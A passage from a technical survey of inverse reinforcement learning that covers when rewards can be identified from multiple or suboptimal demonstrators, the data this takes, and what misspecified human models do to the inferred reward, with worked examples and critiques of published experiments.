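The free value in each state remains even when β is known, and it can matter a great deal in a new environment. For example, a door joins rooms A and B, and at every step a demonstrator with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 either stays or goes through. Whichever room it is in, it chooses the action that leads to room B 71% of the time. It might get a reward of 1 for every step that begins in B, or it might get 0.9 for choosing the action that normally leads to B and nothing for being there. Each reward is a shaped version of the other, and both give odds of e^0.9, or 2.46 to 1, which matches the 71%.

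The two explanations come apart when the circumstances change.

| Situation | Chooses B if being in B gives 1 | Chooses B if the choice itself gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, door open | 71% | 71% |
| γ = 0.5, door open | 62% | 71% |
| γ = 0.9, locked in room A | 50% | 71% |
| Last step before a deadline | 50% | 71% |

A demonstrator who wants to be in B has no reason to push at a locked door, while one who is rewarded for the choice itself keeps pushing. A learner that has seen only the first row cannot predict whether the demonstrator will push, but it could if it had also seen any of the other rows.

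Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in environments with different transitions. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the reward, with its own unknown V. Because the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree, which gives one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknown values per state. If the discount factors or transitions differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

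The precise condition is called value-distinguishing, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it in terms of shaping. The condition rules out cases where shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward in both. In such cases, the learner could not tell the new reward from the old.

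The theorem also allows for the case where no reward fits both policies. That would be a sign that the demonstrators want different things, or that at least one of them does not follow the assumed choice rule. With finite data the equations never balance exactly, so a researcher would have to judge whether sampling error can explain the mismatch.

The theorem requires the learner to know both discount factors and to be certain that the demonstrators share a reward. Both are hard to establish when the demonstrators are people. A restriction on the reward can replace the second demonstrator. If the learner knows that rewards depend only on the room and not on the action, it can rule out the second explanation using only the first row of the table. Cao and colleagues show that this works in general if and only if, for any assignment of values to states that doesn't give every state the same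 value, there is at least one state where the choice of action affects the expected value of the next state.

Perfect demonstrators can also reveal reward magnitudes if the researcher controls the environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh, cited by Cao and colleagues, showed that observing a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments can determine a reward over states up to scale and an added constant. A perfect walker's route through one grid reveals little, but a researcher could compare the two rewards by moving the kiosk closer until the walker switches to it.

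### Deadlines and the shape of the environment

The last row of the table suggests that deadlines are another source of information. A demonstrator looks less far ahead as a deadline approaches, so we can separate present from future rewards by comparing its early and late choices. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study tasks with a fixed number of steps in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

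Kim and colleagues begin with deterministic environments. With β = 1 and a fixed starting state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. The learner can therefore find the difference between any two trajectories' returns from how often the demonstrator takes each one. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means recovering the reward of every state-action pair, up to a constant.

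Each trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with any discounting, so it provides one linear equation in those rewards. The learner can solve for the individual rewards if the possible trajectories are varied enough. When every state-action pair is reachable from every other, this depends on the lengths of the loops in the environment. A long enough deadline makes the reward strongly identifiable if those lengths have no common divisor greater than 1, but otherwise no deadline does.

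A chessboard shows why loop lengths matter. A walker that must move to a neighbouring square at every step alternates between black and white, so every loop has an even length. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 on white ones changes the return by the same amount for all trajectories with the same start and length, so the walker's choices cannot reveal the change. Letting the walker stay put on even one square breaks the alternation and removes the ambiguity.

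Kim and colleagues conclude from this that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse wants from its path through a maze should include a place where the mouse can stay still. This advice assumes that the mouse plans for a known deadline and makes choices according to the maximum entropy model, and a maze cannot guarantee either.

Rewards are harder to identify when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is completely random whatever the demonstrator does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The demonstrator cannot steer towards that state, so it acts uniformly at random, as it would if all the rewards were equal. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to some environments with random transitions. The demonstrator must have enough control in each state, meaning at least as many actions with linearly independent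 effects as there are possible next states. The result also requires suitable loops and a long enough deadline.

### Checking the condition, and doing without it

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly because it covers every possible pair of value functions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a test of a matrix's rank, which is the number of independent equations the matrix contains. For two demonstrators, the matrix has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The same kind of test applies to more demonstrators, with a matrix that has more columns and equations.

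In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The condition also held in a 100-square grid when one demonstrator's moves went astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with probability 0.2. Two demonstrators with different discount factors in the same grid were also enough. In both cases, Rolland and colleagues recovered the true reward up to a constant. They gave the learner optimal soft policies, so these experiments confirm the algebra but do not test how well the method works with a limited number of walks.

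Real environments often contain something that the demonstrator cannot influence, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward then cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. For example, a walker might receive an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day, but this bonus never affects its choices because the walker cannot change the weather.

This ambiguity may be harmless, so Rolland and colleagues also give a rank test for whether every reward that fits the observed demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a particular new environment. They tried it in a grid with 400 states, where wind pushed the walker in a random direction. The reward remained unidentifiable, as the theorem predicts, but after observing four demonstrators under different wind patterns, they could train an optimal policy for a new pattern.

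Knowing the form of the reward can help more than adding demonstrators. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, random shocks to productivity kept the rank at 552, when identification required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. With this assumption the model passed the test, and they recovered the three weights exactly. The quantities must be chosen correctly, because the method cannot represent anything else that affects the firm's reward.

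When the researcher has only estimated the transitions, small errors can make dependent equations look independent in the rank test. Rolland and colleagues provide a safeguard based on singular values, which measure how far a matrix is from losing rank. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01 in each transition matrix, the second-smallest singular value must exceed about 0.025 before the researcher can trust the result.

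### How much data the answer takes

The theorems assume that the learner knows every choice probability. In practice it has to estimate them, and the amount of data this requires depends heavily on β. Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions whose values differ by 1, and the learner knows β. The demonstrator picks the better action with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). The learner estimates the difference in value by converting the observed share of these choices to log odds and dividing by β.

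After n choices, the observed share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes the log odds by 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as much, so the variance of the estimated difference is about

1 / (n·β²·p(1 − p)).

The following table gives the number of choices needed for a standard error of 0.1. The figures are a large-sample calculation from this formula, not published results.

| β | Picks the better action | Choices needed | Expected mistakes among them |
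|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,100 | 19,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 509 | 137 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 228 | 19 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 1 |

At β = 0.1, the demonstrator is so erratic that its preference barely shows. At β = 10, it errs on average once in 22,000 choices, so the learner must wait a long time for a mistake. The formula is also unreliable at β = 10, because a learner who sees 22,000 choices has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes, and the estimated difference would then be infinite.

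The β that lets a learner estimate a difference in value from the fewest choices is about 2.4 divided by that difference, so no single β is best for every comparison. In the bottom-middle square, going right is worth 4 more than stepping into the mud and 0.81 more than bumping into the wall. If each comparison is treated as a separate two-way choice, the best β is 0.6 for the first and about 3 for the second.

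Comparing two demonstrators can require far more data, even when they pass the rank test. In the two-room example, suppose the true reward is for being in B and the learner already knows the first demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly. If the second demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.5, about 27 of its choices reduce the standard error to the difference between the two explanations' predictions. If its discount factor is 0.89, the explanations predict choice probabilities of 70.9% and 71.1%, and the same precision takes about 48,000 choices. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the equations are nearly dependent, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

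The demonstrator also has to visit the relevant states. A skilled walker makes few mistakes, so it seldom reaches the states where its mistakes would be informative. Under the Boltzmann rule over ordinary action values, a walker ends up at the kiosk in about three walks in a thousand at β = 1 and in fewer than one in a trillion at β = 5. The learner can tell that the kiosk is not much better than home, but it will never see enough visits to measure the kiosk's reward. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the demonstrator act long enough to try every action in every state infinitely often.

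All of these calculations also need the right choice rule. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the idealised entropy model. Their results still hold if another strongly convex function replaces the entropy, but the learner has to know which one, because that function determines how choice frequencies translate into values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that even a small mismatch between the assumed rule and the true one can cause a large error in the reward.

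## Theory: what several suboptimal demonstrators reveal when their error is bounded

A learner that does not know how a demonstrator makes choices may still know roughly how good the demonstrator is. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing company whose drivers range from professionals to newcomers. The company may know roughly how far each driver falls short of optimal driving without knowing how any of them decides when to brake.

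A learner can use this knowledge without assuming a choice rule. It takes an upper limit ε on each demonstrator's suboptimality and keeps every reward under which the demonstrator stays within that limit. The rewards that survive form the feasible reward set. If d is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a reward r survives when

r·d′ − r·d ≤ ε for the occupancy measure d′ of every possible policy,

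where r·d, the average reward weighted by d, equals the return times 1 − γ, so ε here limits the average loss per step. Each inequality is linear in the unknown rewards.

### Two demonstrators and two actions

Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between actions A and B, each with an unknown reward between 0 and 1. The choice depends only on the difference Δ = r(A) − r(B), which lies between −1 and 1.

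The first demonstrator takes A nine times out of ten, and the learner knows that this demonstrator loses at most 0.1. If Δ is positive, the demonstrator loses 0.1Δ, which is always within the limit. If Δ is negative, it loses 0.9|Δ|, so Δ cannot be below −0.11. A second demonstrator always takes B and loses at most 0.3, so Δ cannot be above 0.3. The first demonstrator rules out rewards that strongly favour B and the second rules out those that strongly favour A, leaving about a fifth of the original range.

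The learner makes no assumption about why either demonstrator takes B. The cause could be a random slip, a false belief or short-sightedness. This is the main appeal of the approach, because systematic errors mislead a learner that models only random ones.

The limits have to be true, however. If Δ is really 0.6, the second demonstrator loses 0.6, and a learner that assumes the limit of 0.3 discards the true reward. The learner could not detect this mistake from the data. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies any limit, even zero. The feasible set is therefore never empty, and false limits do not produce a contradiction.

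### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

Poiani and colleagues assume that the learner observes one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones. For each weaker demonstrator, the learner knows an upper bound ξ on the return it loses from any starting state. In the choice between A and B, an optimal demonstrator who takes A shows that Δ is at least 0. A weaker one who takes B with ξ = 0.5 shows that Δ is at most 0.5. In a square of possible rewards, with r(A) on one axis and r(B) on the other, the optimal demonstrator's choice rules out half the square, and the weaker one's choice rules out a quarter of the remaining half. With ξ = 0.1, it would rule out 81% of that half.

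In the nine-square grid, a perfect walker's route doesn't determine the size of the mud's penalty. Suppose the learner knows every reward except the mud's, and a second walker goes through the mud and loses at most 3.6. The mud comes on the second move, where rewards are discounted by 0.9, so its penalty is at most 3.6/0.9 = 4. A penalty of zero would also fit, unless the learner knows that the second walker loses at least some positive amount. Poiani and colleagues extend their theorem to such lower limits.

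For the general case, let ζ(s, a) be the loss from taking action a once in state s and then following the optimal demonstrator. A weaker demonstrator's total loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the demonstrator incurs it. Since the total is at most ξ, each single loss satisfies

ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ / (expected discounted number of times the weaker demonstrator takes a in s).

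A weaker demonstrator therefore gives information only about actions that it takes and the optimal demonstrator avoids. If it copies the optimal demonstrator, it adds nothing. It also adds nothing if its error bound ξ is 1/(1 − γ) or more, because no policy can lose more than that when rewards are between 0 and 1.

Poiani and colleagues describe three situations in which a researcher could work out ξ without knowing the reward. The weaker demonstrator might plan perfectly for slightly different transitions, plan perfectly with a different discount factor γ′, or follow a policy close to the optimal one. For the second situation, they prove that

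ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

is a valid limit. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, this gives 1.8 on a scale where the largest possible loss is 10. For the short-sighted walker with γ′ = 0.3 it gives 17, which is no limit at all. The formula is informative only if γ′ is above 0.8, so it covers mild short-sightedness and not the kind that sends the walker to the kiosk.

### The price in samples

Weaker demonstrators reduce the ambiguity, but they do not reduce the data that the learner needs. Poiani and colleagues suppose that the learner can query any state-action pair and receive a sampled next state, along with one sampled action from each demonstrator. They ask how many queries it takes to estimate the whole feasible set to within accuracy ε (here a distance between sets, not a limit on suboptimality) with probability at least 1 − δ. With S states and A actions, some problems require at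 least on the order of

SA(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

queries. The optimal demonstrator alone already makes this many necessary. The weaker ones can add a further requirement, which grows as their rarest action becomes rarer.

Their algorithm queries every pair equally often. It matches the lower bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors, if ξ/π_min ≤ 1 for every weaker demonstrator, where π_min is the smallest non-zero probability with which any of them takes an action. Poiani and colleagues describe this condition as the weaker demonstrators being close enough to optimal, but it depends just as much on how consistently they act. If they never vary their choices, π_min is 1 and ξ can be as large as 1, but if one of them takes some action 1% of the time, every ξ must be 0.01 or less. An occasional random slip is therefore enough to break the condition, which leaves a gap between the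 number of queries the algorithm needs and the lower bound.

Poiani and colleagues also ran a small test on a forest-management problem with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9. As weaker demonstrators, they used the intermediate policies that a planning algorithm produced before it reached the optimal one. The limits on ζ fell well below 10 for many state-action pairs, and the limits estimated from samples were almost identical to the exact ones. But they computed each ξ from the true reward, so the test shows how much true limits help, not how a researcher would find them.

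### Dropping the optimal demonstrator

Often no optimal demonstrator is available. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define a feasible set for a single demonstrator whose suboptimality lies in a known range from L to U. A positive L has the advantage of excluding the constant reward, but it can split the set. If the demonstrator who takes A nine times out of ten loses between 0.05 and 0.1, then Δ is either above 0.5 or between −0.11 and −0.06, and the learner cannot tell which action is better.

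In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. They use only an upper limit on each demonstrator's error and keep the rewards that satisfy all of these limits. (The lead author, Kihyun Kim, is not the Kim who wrote the work on deadlines.)

Checking every alternative policy would be hopeless, since a grid with 400 squares and five actions has roughly 10^280 deterministic policies. Linear programming avoids this. A reward r is in the set if there is a number v(s) for each state such that

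v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, and

(1 − γ)·E[v(start)] − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

The first line makes v(s) at least as large as the best return available from s. The second compares each demonstrator with that upper bound. For the same grid, this gives 2,000 inequalities plus one per demonstrator.

Kim and colleagues also require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, because otherwise shrinking the reward would satisfy any limit. This makes the limits awkward to declare, because a limit of 0.1 means a tenth of the true reward's total, which nobody knows before recovering the reward.

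Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, since it only adds an inequality. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α the share of time that the new one spends elsewhere. Kim and colleagues prove that the set becomes strictly smaller if the new demonstrator's limit satisfies

ε′ < α / |Z|.

The proof considers a reward that has the same value on every pair the earlier demonstrators visited and is zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, while the new one loses α/|Z|, so the new limit excludes this reward. The condition is very strict in large environments. If earlier demonstrators visited 400 pairs and the new one spends a tenth of its time elsewhere, its limit must be below 0.00025. In general, the set shrinks if and only if the new demonstrator would lose more than ε′ under some reward still in it.

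### Closeness to the optimal policy, or coverage

Kim and colleagues assess the rewards left in the set by finding the one under which the optimal policy's occupancy measure, d*, falls furthest short of optimal. They call this shortfall the gap. A gap of zero means the optimal policy is optimal under every reward in the set.

Their first bound is for demonstrators who behave much like the optimal policy:

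gap ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε),

where the minimum runs over all weighted mixtures of demonstrators, ε is the mixture's average limit, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in time spent on each pair. The mixture loses at most ε. Switching from the mixture to the optimal policy changes the return by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1. In a one-step choice, a demonstrator who picks the best action 95% of the time with a limit of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.15.

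Demonstrators can also be useful when none of them behaves much like the optimal policy. Suppose each walk starts at one of two forks with equal probability and ends after one choice. At both forks, the good path has a reward of 0.35 and the bad path 0.15. One demonstrator takes the good path at the first fork and the bad path at the second, and another does the opposite. Each loses 0.1 on average, and the learner is given this limit. The bound above is 1.1, which is useless because the optimal policy cannot fall short by more than 0.5 here under any permitted reward.

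Calculating the gap directly gives a better answer. With the first demonstrator alone, the gap is 0.5, because its demonstrations don't rule out a reward that puts everything on the bad path at the second fork. With both demonstrators, the gap falls to 0.2. At least one of them takes the good path at each fork, so the optimal policy cannot lose more than their combined loss. The second demonstrator is no better than the first, and the improvement comes entirely from its taking different paths.

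A gap of 0.2 still allows a badly wrong reward. If we swap the rewards of the good and bad paths at both forks, the two demonstrators exchange roles and both stay within their limits. A planner using the swapped reward would take the bad path every time.

### The coverage theorem and its limits

Kim and colleagues' second bound tries to capture this benefit of coverage in general. Take any wrong reward r̃, meaning one under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, such that

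(r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0, and

εₖ − δ ≤ (suboptimality of k under r′) ≤ εₖ.

The first condition means that the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′. The second means that k's error under r′ is close to its limit, εₖ. Together, they imply that k trails the optimal policy by more than εₖ − δ under r̃. The optimal policy itself falls short of the best value under r̃ by more than δ, so k's error exceeds εₖ and the learner discards r̃. If such a pair exists for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ.

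For example, suppose A is the best of three actions and a demonstrator whose loss is at most 0.3 always takes B. Let r′ give 0.5 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.3 to C, so that the demonstrator loses 0.3. A wrong reward that overrates C, giving 0.4 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.55 to C, would make the loss 0.5, which is above the limit. The learner therefore discards this reward, even though the demonstrator has never taken A or C.

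This works for many individual rewards, but the theorem requires it to work for all of them. Suppose r̃ puts the whole reward on an action that the optimal policy never takes. The optimal policy earns nothing under r̃, so it cannot outperform any demonstrator, while under r′ it does at least as well as all of them. The first condition therefore fails for every k and r′. As stated, the theorem cannot give a bound below the largest share of time that some policy could spend on such an action. In a one-step choice that share is 1, which is already the largest possible gap.

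Coverage also cannot push the gap below the smallest declared limit, unless that limit is so loose that it excludes nothing. One can start from a constant reward and move a little of it onto an action that the optimal policy never takes, just enough for the best policy under the new reward to gain an amount equal to the smallest limit. No demonstrator loses more than this amount, so the new reward stays in the set, and the optimal policy loses exactly this amount. Coverage can make up for demonstrators who behave differently from the optimal policy, but a small gap still requires at least one demonstrator whose loss is small, and the learner must know that it is small.

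### When likelihood and ranking methods keep the wrong reward

Kim and colleagues prove that two common kinds of method, MaxEnt IRL with a fixed β for each demonstrator and learning from rankings of demonstrations, can still have a large error even when the first bound is as small as we like.

The MaxEnt example has two actions, A and B. One good demonstrator takes A 99% of the time, with an error limit of 0.01. Several others always take B, with a limit of 1, which conveys no information. The feasible-set learner therefore uses only the good demonstrator's data, which imply that B is better than A by at most about 0.01. MaxEnt IRL pools all the choices. If β is 1 for everyone, three bad demonstrators are enough for it to assign the whole reward to B, and more data in the same mixture would not help.

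Lower positive values of β for bad demonstrators weaken this effect without removing it. With β = 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones, Kim and colleagues' construction needs 95 bad demonstrators to make the learner prefer B by at least 0.5. If β were 0 for the bad demonstrators, the learner would ignore them. The proof assumes that each β is fixed in advance, so it does not cover methods that estimate each demonstrator's expertise from the data.

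In the ranking example, a good demonstrator always takes A, two middling ones nearly always take B, and a bad one always takes C. The learner receives three comparisons, which place each of the others above the bad demonstrator. Two of the three favour B over C, and the ranking method gives all the reward to B. If the middling demonstrators take A 5% of the time and the learner also receives comparisons placing the good demonstrator above each of them, the same method gives all the reward to A. The example shows that incomplete rankings can mislead, which matters when demonstrators specialise in different tasks and nobody can rank them.

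### Choosing one reward from the set

A planner needs a single reward, and the set always contains useless ones such as the constant reward. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three ways to proceed: pick any reward in the set, choose the policy that does least badly in the worst case, or average over the set. In the first two-action example, where Δ lies between −0.11 and 0.3, an arbitrary pick could favour either action. Under the worst-case rule, the planner chooses A 73% of the time, and an equally weighted average of Δ favours A. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to all rewards in a box favours some policies over others.

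Kim and colleagues use a different rule. They choose the reward that maximises

r·(d̄ − d_base),

where d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and d_base belongs to a baseline policy that the researcher assumes to be much worse. They suggest a uniformly random policy if no natural baseline exists. The constant reward gives a score of zero, so the rule avoids it whenever it can find something better.

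The choice of baseline can change which action the inferred reward favours. In the two-action example, the two demonstrators take A 45% of the time on average, while a random policy takes it 50% of the time. With the random policy as the baseline, the rule selects Δ = −0.11, which favours B. With a baseline that always takes B, the rule selects Δ = 0.3 from the same feasible set, which favours A. If A is truly better, the demonstrators do worse than the random policy, which violates the assumption that they do better than the baseline, but a learner that does not know the reward cannot check this.

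Kim and colleagues also describe two kinds of extra constraint. The first uses the knowledge that one demonstrator beats another by a positive margin, which rules out the constant reward. The second penalizes state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. This removes many degenerate rewards, but it also penalizes the best route if nobody has demonstrated it.

### The portal experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals. A walker can move in four directions or choose "in", which carries it from a portal's entrance to its exit and does nothing elsewhere. Walks start on a random square. The optimal walker takes the best action at every entrance, while the demonstrators do so at only some entrances and otherwise follow the best route for a grid without portals.

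In the first case, demonstrator k knows portals 1 to k, so later demonstrators are better and the twentieth is optimal. In the second, demonstrator k knows only portal k, so quality stays low as demonstrators are added, but coverage grows. Each demonstrator supplied 100 walks of 40 steps, with γ = 0.95, a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator and β = 1 for the MaxEnt comparison. The score is the optimal policy's suboptimality under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

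| Case and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Better demonstrators added, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Better demonstrators added, MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The two cases have the same design when there is only one demonstrator, so the difference between 0.428 and 0.389 roughly shows the chance variation. The improvements are much larger than that. The second case is more striking because no demonstrator knew more than a twentieth of the portals.

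However, the score has a serious flaw. A constant reward would score a perfect 0 with any number of demonstrators, since the optimal policy loses nothing under it. The traditional test, which trains a new policy on the recovered reward, would reveal the problem. Kim and colleagues' selection rule makes a constant reward unlikely here, but the scores do not measure how well a planner would do with the recovered rewards.

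The limits also cannot account for the whole improvement. With every limit at 0.1, the gap of the feasible set cannot fall below 0.1, for the reason given above. The scores of 0.043 and 0.002 are lower, so the selection rule must have chosen rewards much better than the worst in the set. Kim and colleagues attribute the second case to their coverage theorem, but the theorem as stated guarantees nothing below about 0.6, because a policy that walks to the middle of the grid and stands still spends about 60% of its discounted time on an action the optimal walker never takes. The experiment does not include a run with the selection rule and no limits, which would show how much the limits contributed.

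MaxEnt IRL was also handicapped because the rewards had to add up to 1, so the learner could not offset a wrong β by rescaling them, as it normally can. The soft Bellman equations then imply that a demonstrator with β = 1 stands still at least 7% of the time on every square without a portal entrance, whatever the reward. The real demonstrators always kept moving towards the goal, so no permitted reward could fit them well. A fairer comparison would tune β or allow larger rewards. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking method, which they report did worse than both and needs an ordering that the data did not supply.

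### Language models and arithmetic tools

The feasible set is much harder to estimate in large environments. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner must query the demonstrator at least once in every state, even when the rewards and transitions are linear, because the demonstrator's choice in one unseen state can change which rewards are feasible. They propose grading each individual reward by how far the demonstrator's suboptimality under that reward lies outside the declared range, which takes far fewer samples than estimating the whole set.

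For large problems, Kim and colleagues turn the constraints into penalties and train neural networks to keep them small on the recorded data, which no longer guarantees that the constraints hold outside that data. They tested this on arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote the placeholder "unknown" wherever another was needed. The learner was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with 2,000 tasks for training and 200 for validation.

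The test checked whether the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Over ten runs, the feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five, and averaged 0.702. MaxEnt averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure to the poor quality of the pooled demonstrations, most of which contain placeholders. That does not fully explain why MaxEnt would score an answer with a wrong tool name above the correct one, since the correct answer contains no placeholders.

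MaxEnt had only the demonstrations, again with β fixed at 1, whereas the feasible-set method also had a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown". The feasible-set objective directly rewarded the difference between the demonstrations and this baseline, so the method could learn that a correct tool name is better than a placeholder without using the limits.

The network in this test learned advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than separate rewards and values. Advantages are enough to rank answers to the same kind of question. But they already include the consequences of each action in the environment where the learner estimated them, so a planner cannot simply reuse them as rewards when those consequences change.

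## Theory and tests: what happens when the demonstrator is modelled wrongly

Limits on suboptimality let a learner avoid assuming a choice rule, but somebody has to know the limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot infer both what a demonstrator wants and how it errs in pursuing it from behaviour without further assumptions.

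A demonstrator can be described by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward is.

### A maximiser and a minimiser

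The perfect walker in the nine-square grid goes right, right, up, up. It would take this route whether it was maximising the true reward R or minimising −R, which assigns −10 to home, −2 to the kiosk and 4 to mud. But a planner that took −R as the reward and maximised it would step in and out of the mud forever, for a true return of −18.9, the lowest possible.

A second environment resolved other ambiguities but does not help with this one, because maximising R and minimising −R produce the same behaviour in every environment. The learner could move the kiosk or block a square and still not tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that, if a learner knows nothing about the planner, any policy it follows will incur at least half the maximum possible loss under some reward.

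When two explanations fit equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Changing the maximiser of R into the minimiser of −R takes two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length.

Some useless explanations may be shorter than the true one. For example, the demonstrator might want nothing and follow a fixed policy, or it might get a reward of 1 for whatever it does and look only one step ahead. Any program that outputs a planner and reward that fit the demonstrator's behaviour needs only a short addition to output one of these instead, so these useless explanations are always close to the shortest possible.

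The true explanation is probably longer because it has to specify every bias in detail. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is longer. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The near-tie between R and −R does not depend on the conjecture, and it holds in any language that can express a minus sign briefly.

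### Assumptions that break the tie

The learner can rule out −R with the modest assumption that the walker does better than random movement under its own reward. Under R, the walker's return is 7.29 and random movement's is about −0.7. Under −R, the signs reverse, so the walker does far worse than random movement.

This assumption also rules out a reward of zero, but it still allows a reward of 1 for whatever the walker does, so every mistake counts as a preference. The learner could exclude that too by assuming that rewards depend on squares and not on moves.

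Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they specify what counts as roughly rational behaviour and cannot be derived from observation. They do not consider the problem hopeless, since people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong because people's errors are often systematic.

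Researchers can also use tasks with known rewards to learn how demonstrators err, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues did in simulation in 2019. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning to do this, without specifying the type of suboptimality in advance. The approach still requires known rewards for the training tasks and demonstrators who err in similar ways on new tasks.

### Which wrong models still give the right answer

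Most methods simply assume a choice rule. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in that assumption are harmless. Let f be the assumed rule and g the demonstrator's actual rule, each a function from rewards to policies. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes g(R*). With unlimited data it settles on a reward R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R*).

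The learner assumes that the demonstrator turns a reward into a policy through a function f, while the demonstrator actually uses g. The model is misspecified if f and g differ. The learner observes the policy that g produces from the true reward R*, and infers a reward R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that the inferred reward is equivalent to R* when f is correct, and that f can produce every policy that g produces.

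Skalse and Abate consider two definitions of equivalence between two reward functions. The weaker requires only that they have the same optimal policies, and the stronger that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | none | none |
| Boltzmann rule over ordinary optimal values | any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | a wrong β |
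| Soft-optimal policy, as in MaxEnt IRL | no simple description | a wrong β |

The slipping walker with p = 0.53 shows how the two standards differ. In the bottom-middle square it goes right 60% of the time and makes each of the other moves 13% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers that each alternative is worth 1.5 less than going right. It correctly identifies the best move, but it rates stepping into the mud no worse than bumping into the wall.

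MaxEnt IRL is less tolerant because the soft-optimal policy does not always favour the best action. In the earlier example of two Boltzmann recipes, a MaxEnt learner given data from the ordinary rule could choose the worse of two actions.

A wrong β only rescales the reward, as shown earlier. But if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transitions, none of these models guarantees even the right optimal policies. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error of either kind would still leave the optimal policies similar. In their next paper, they measured the size of the error and reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

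### How small errors become large ones

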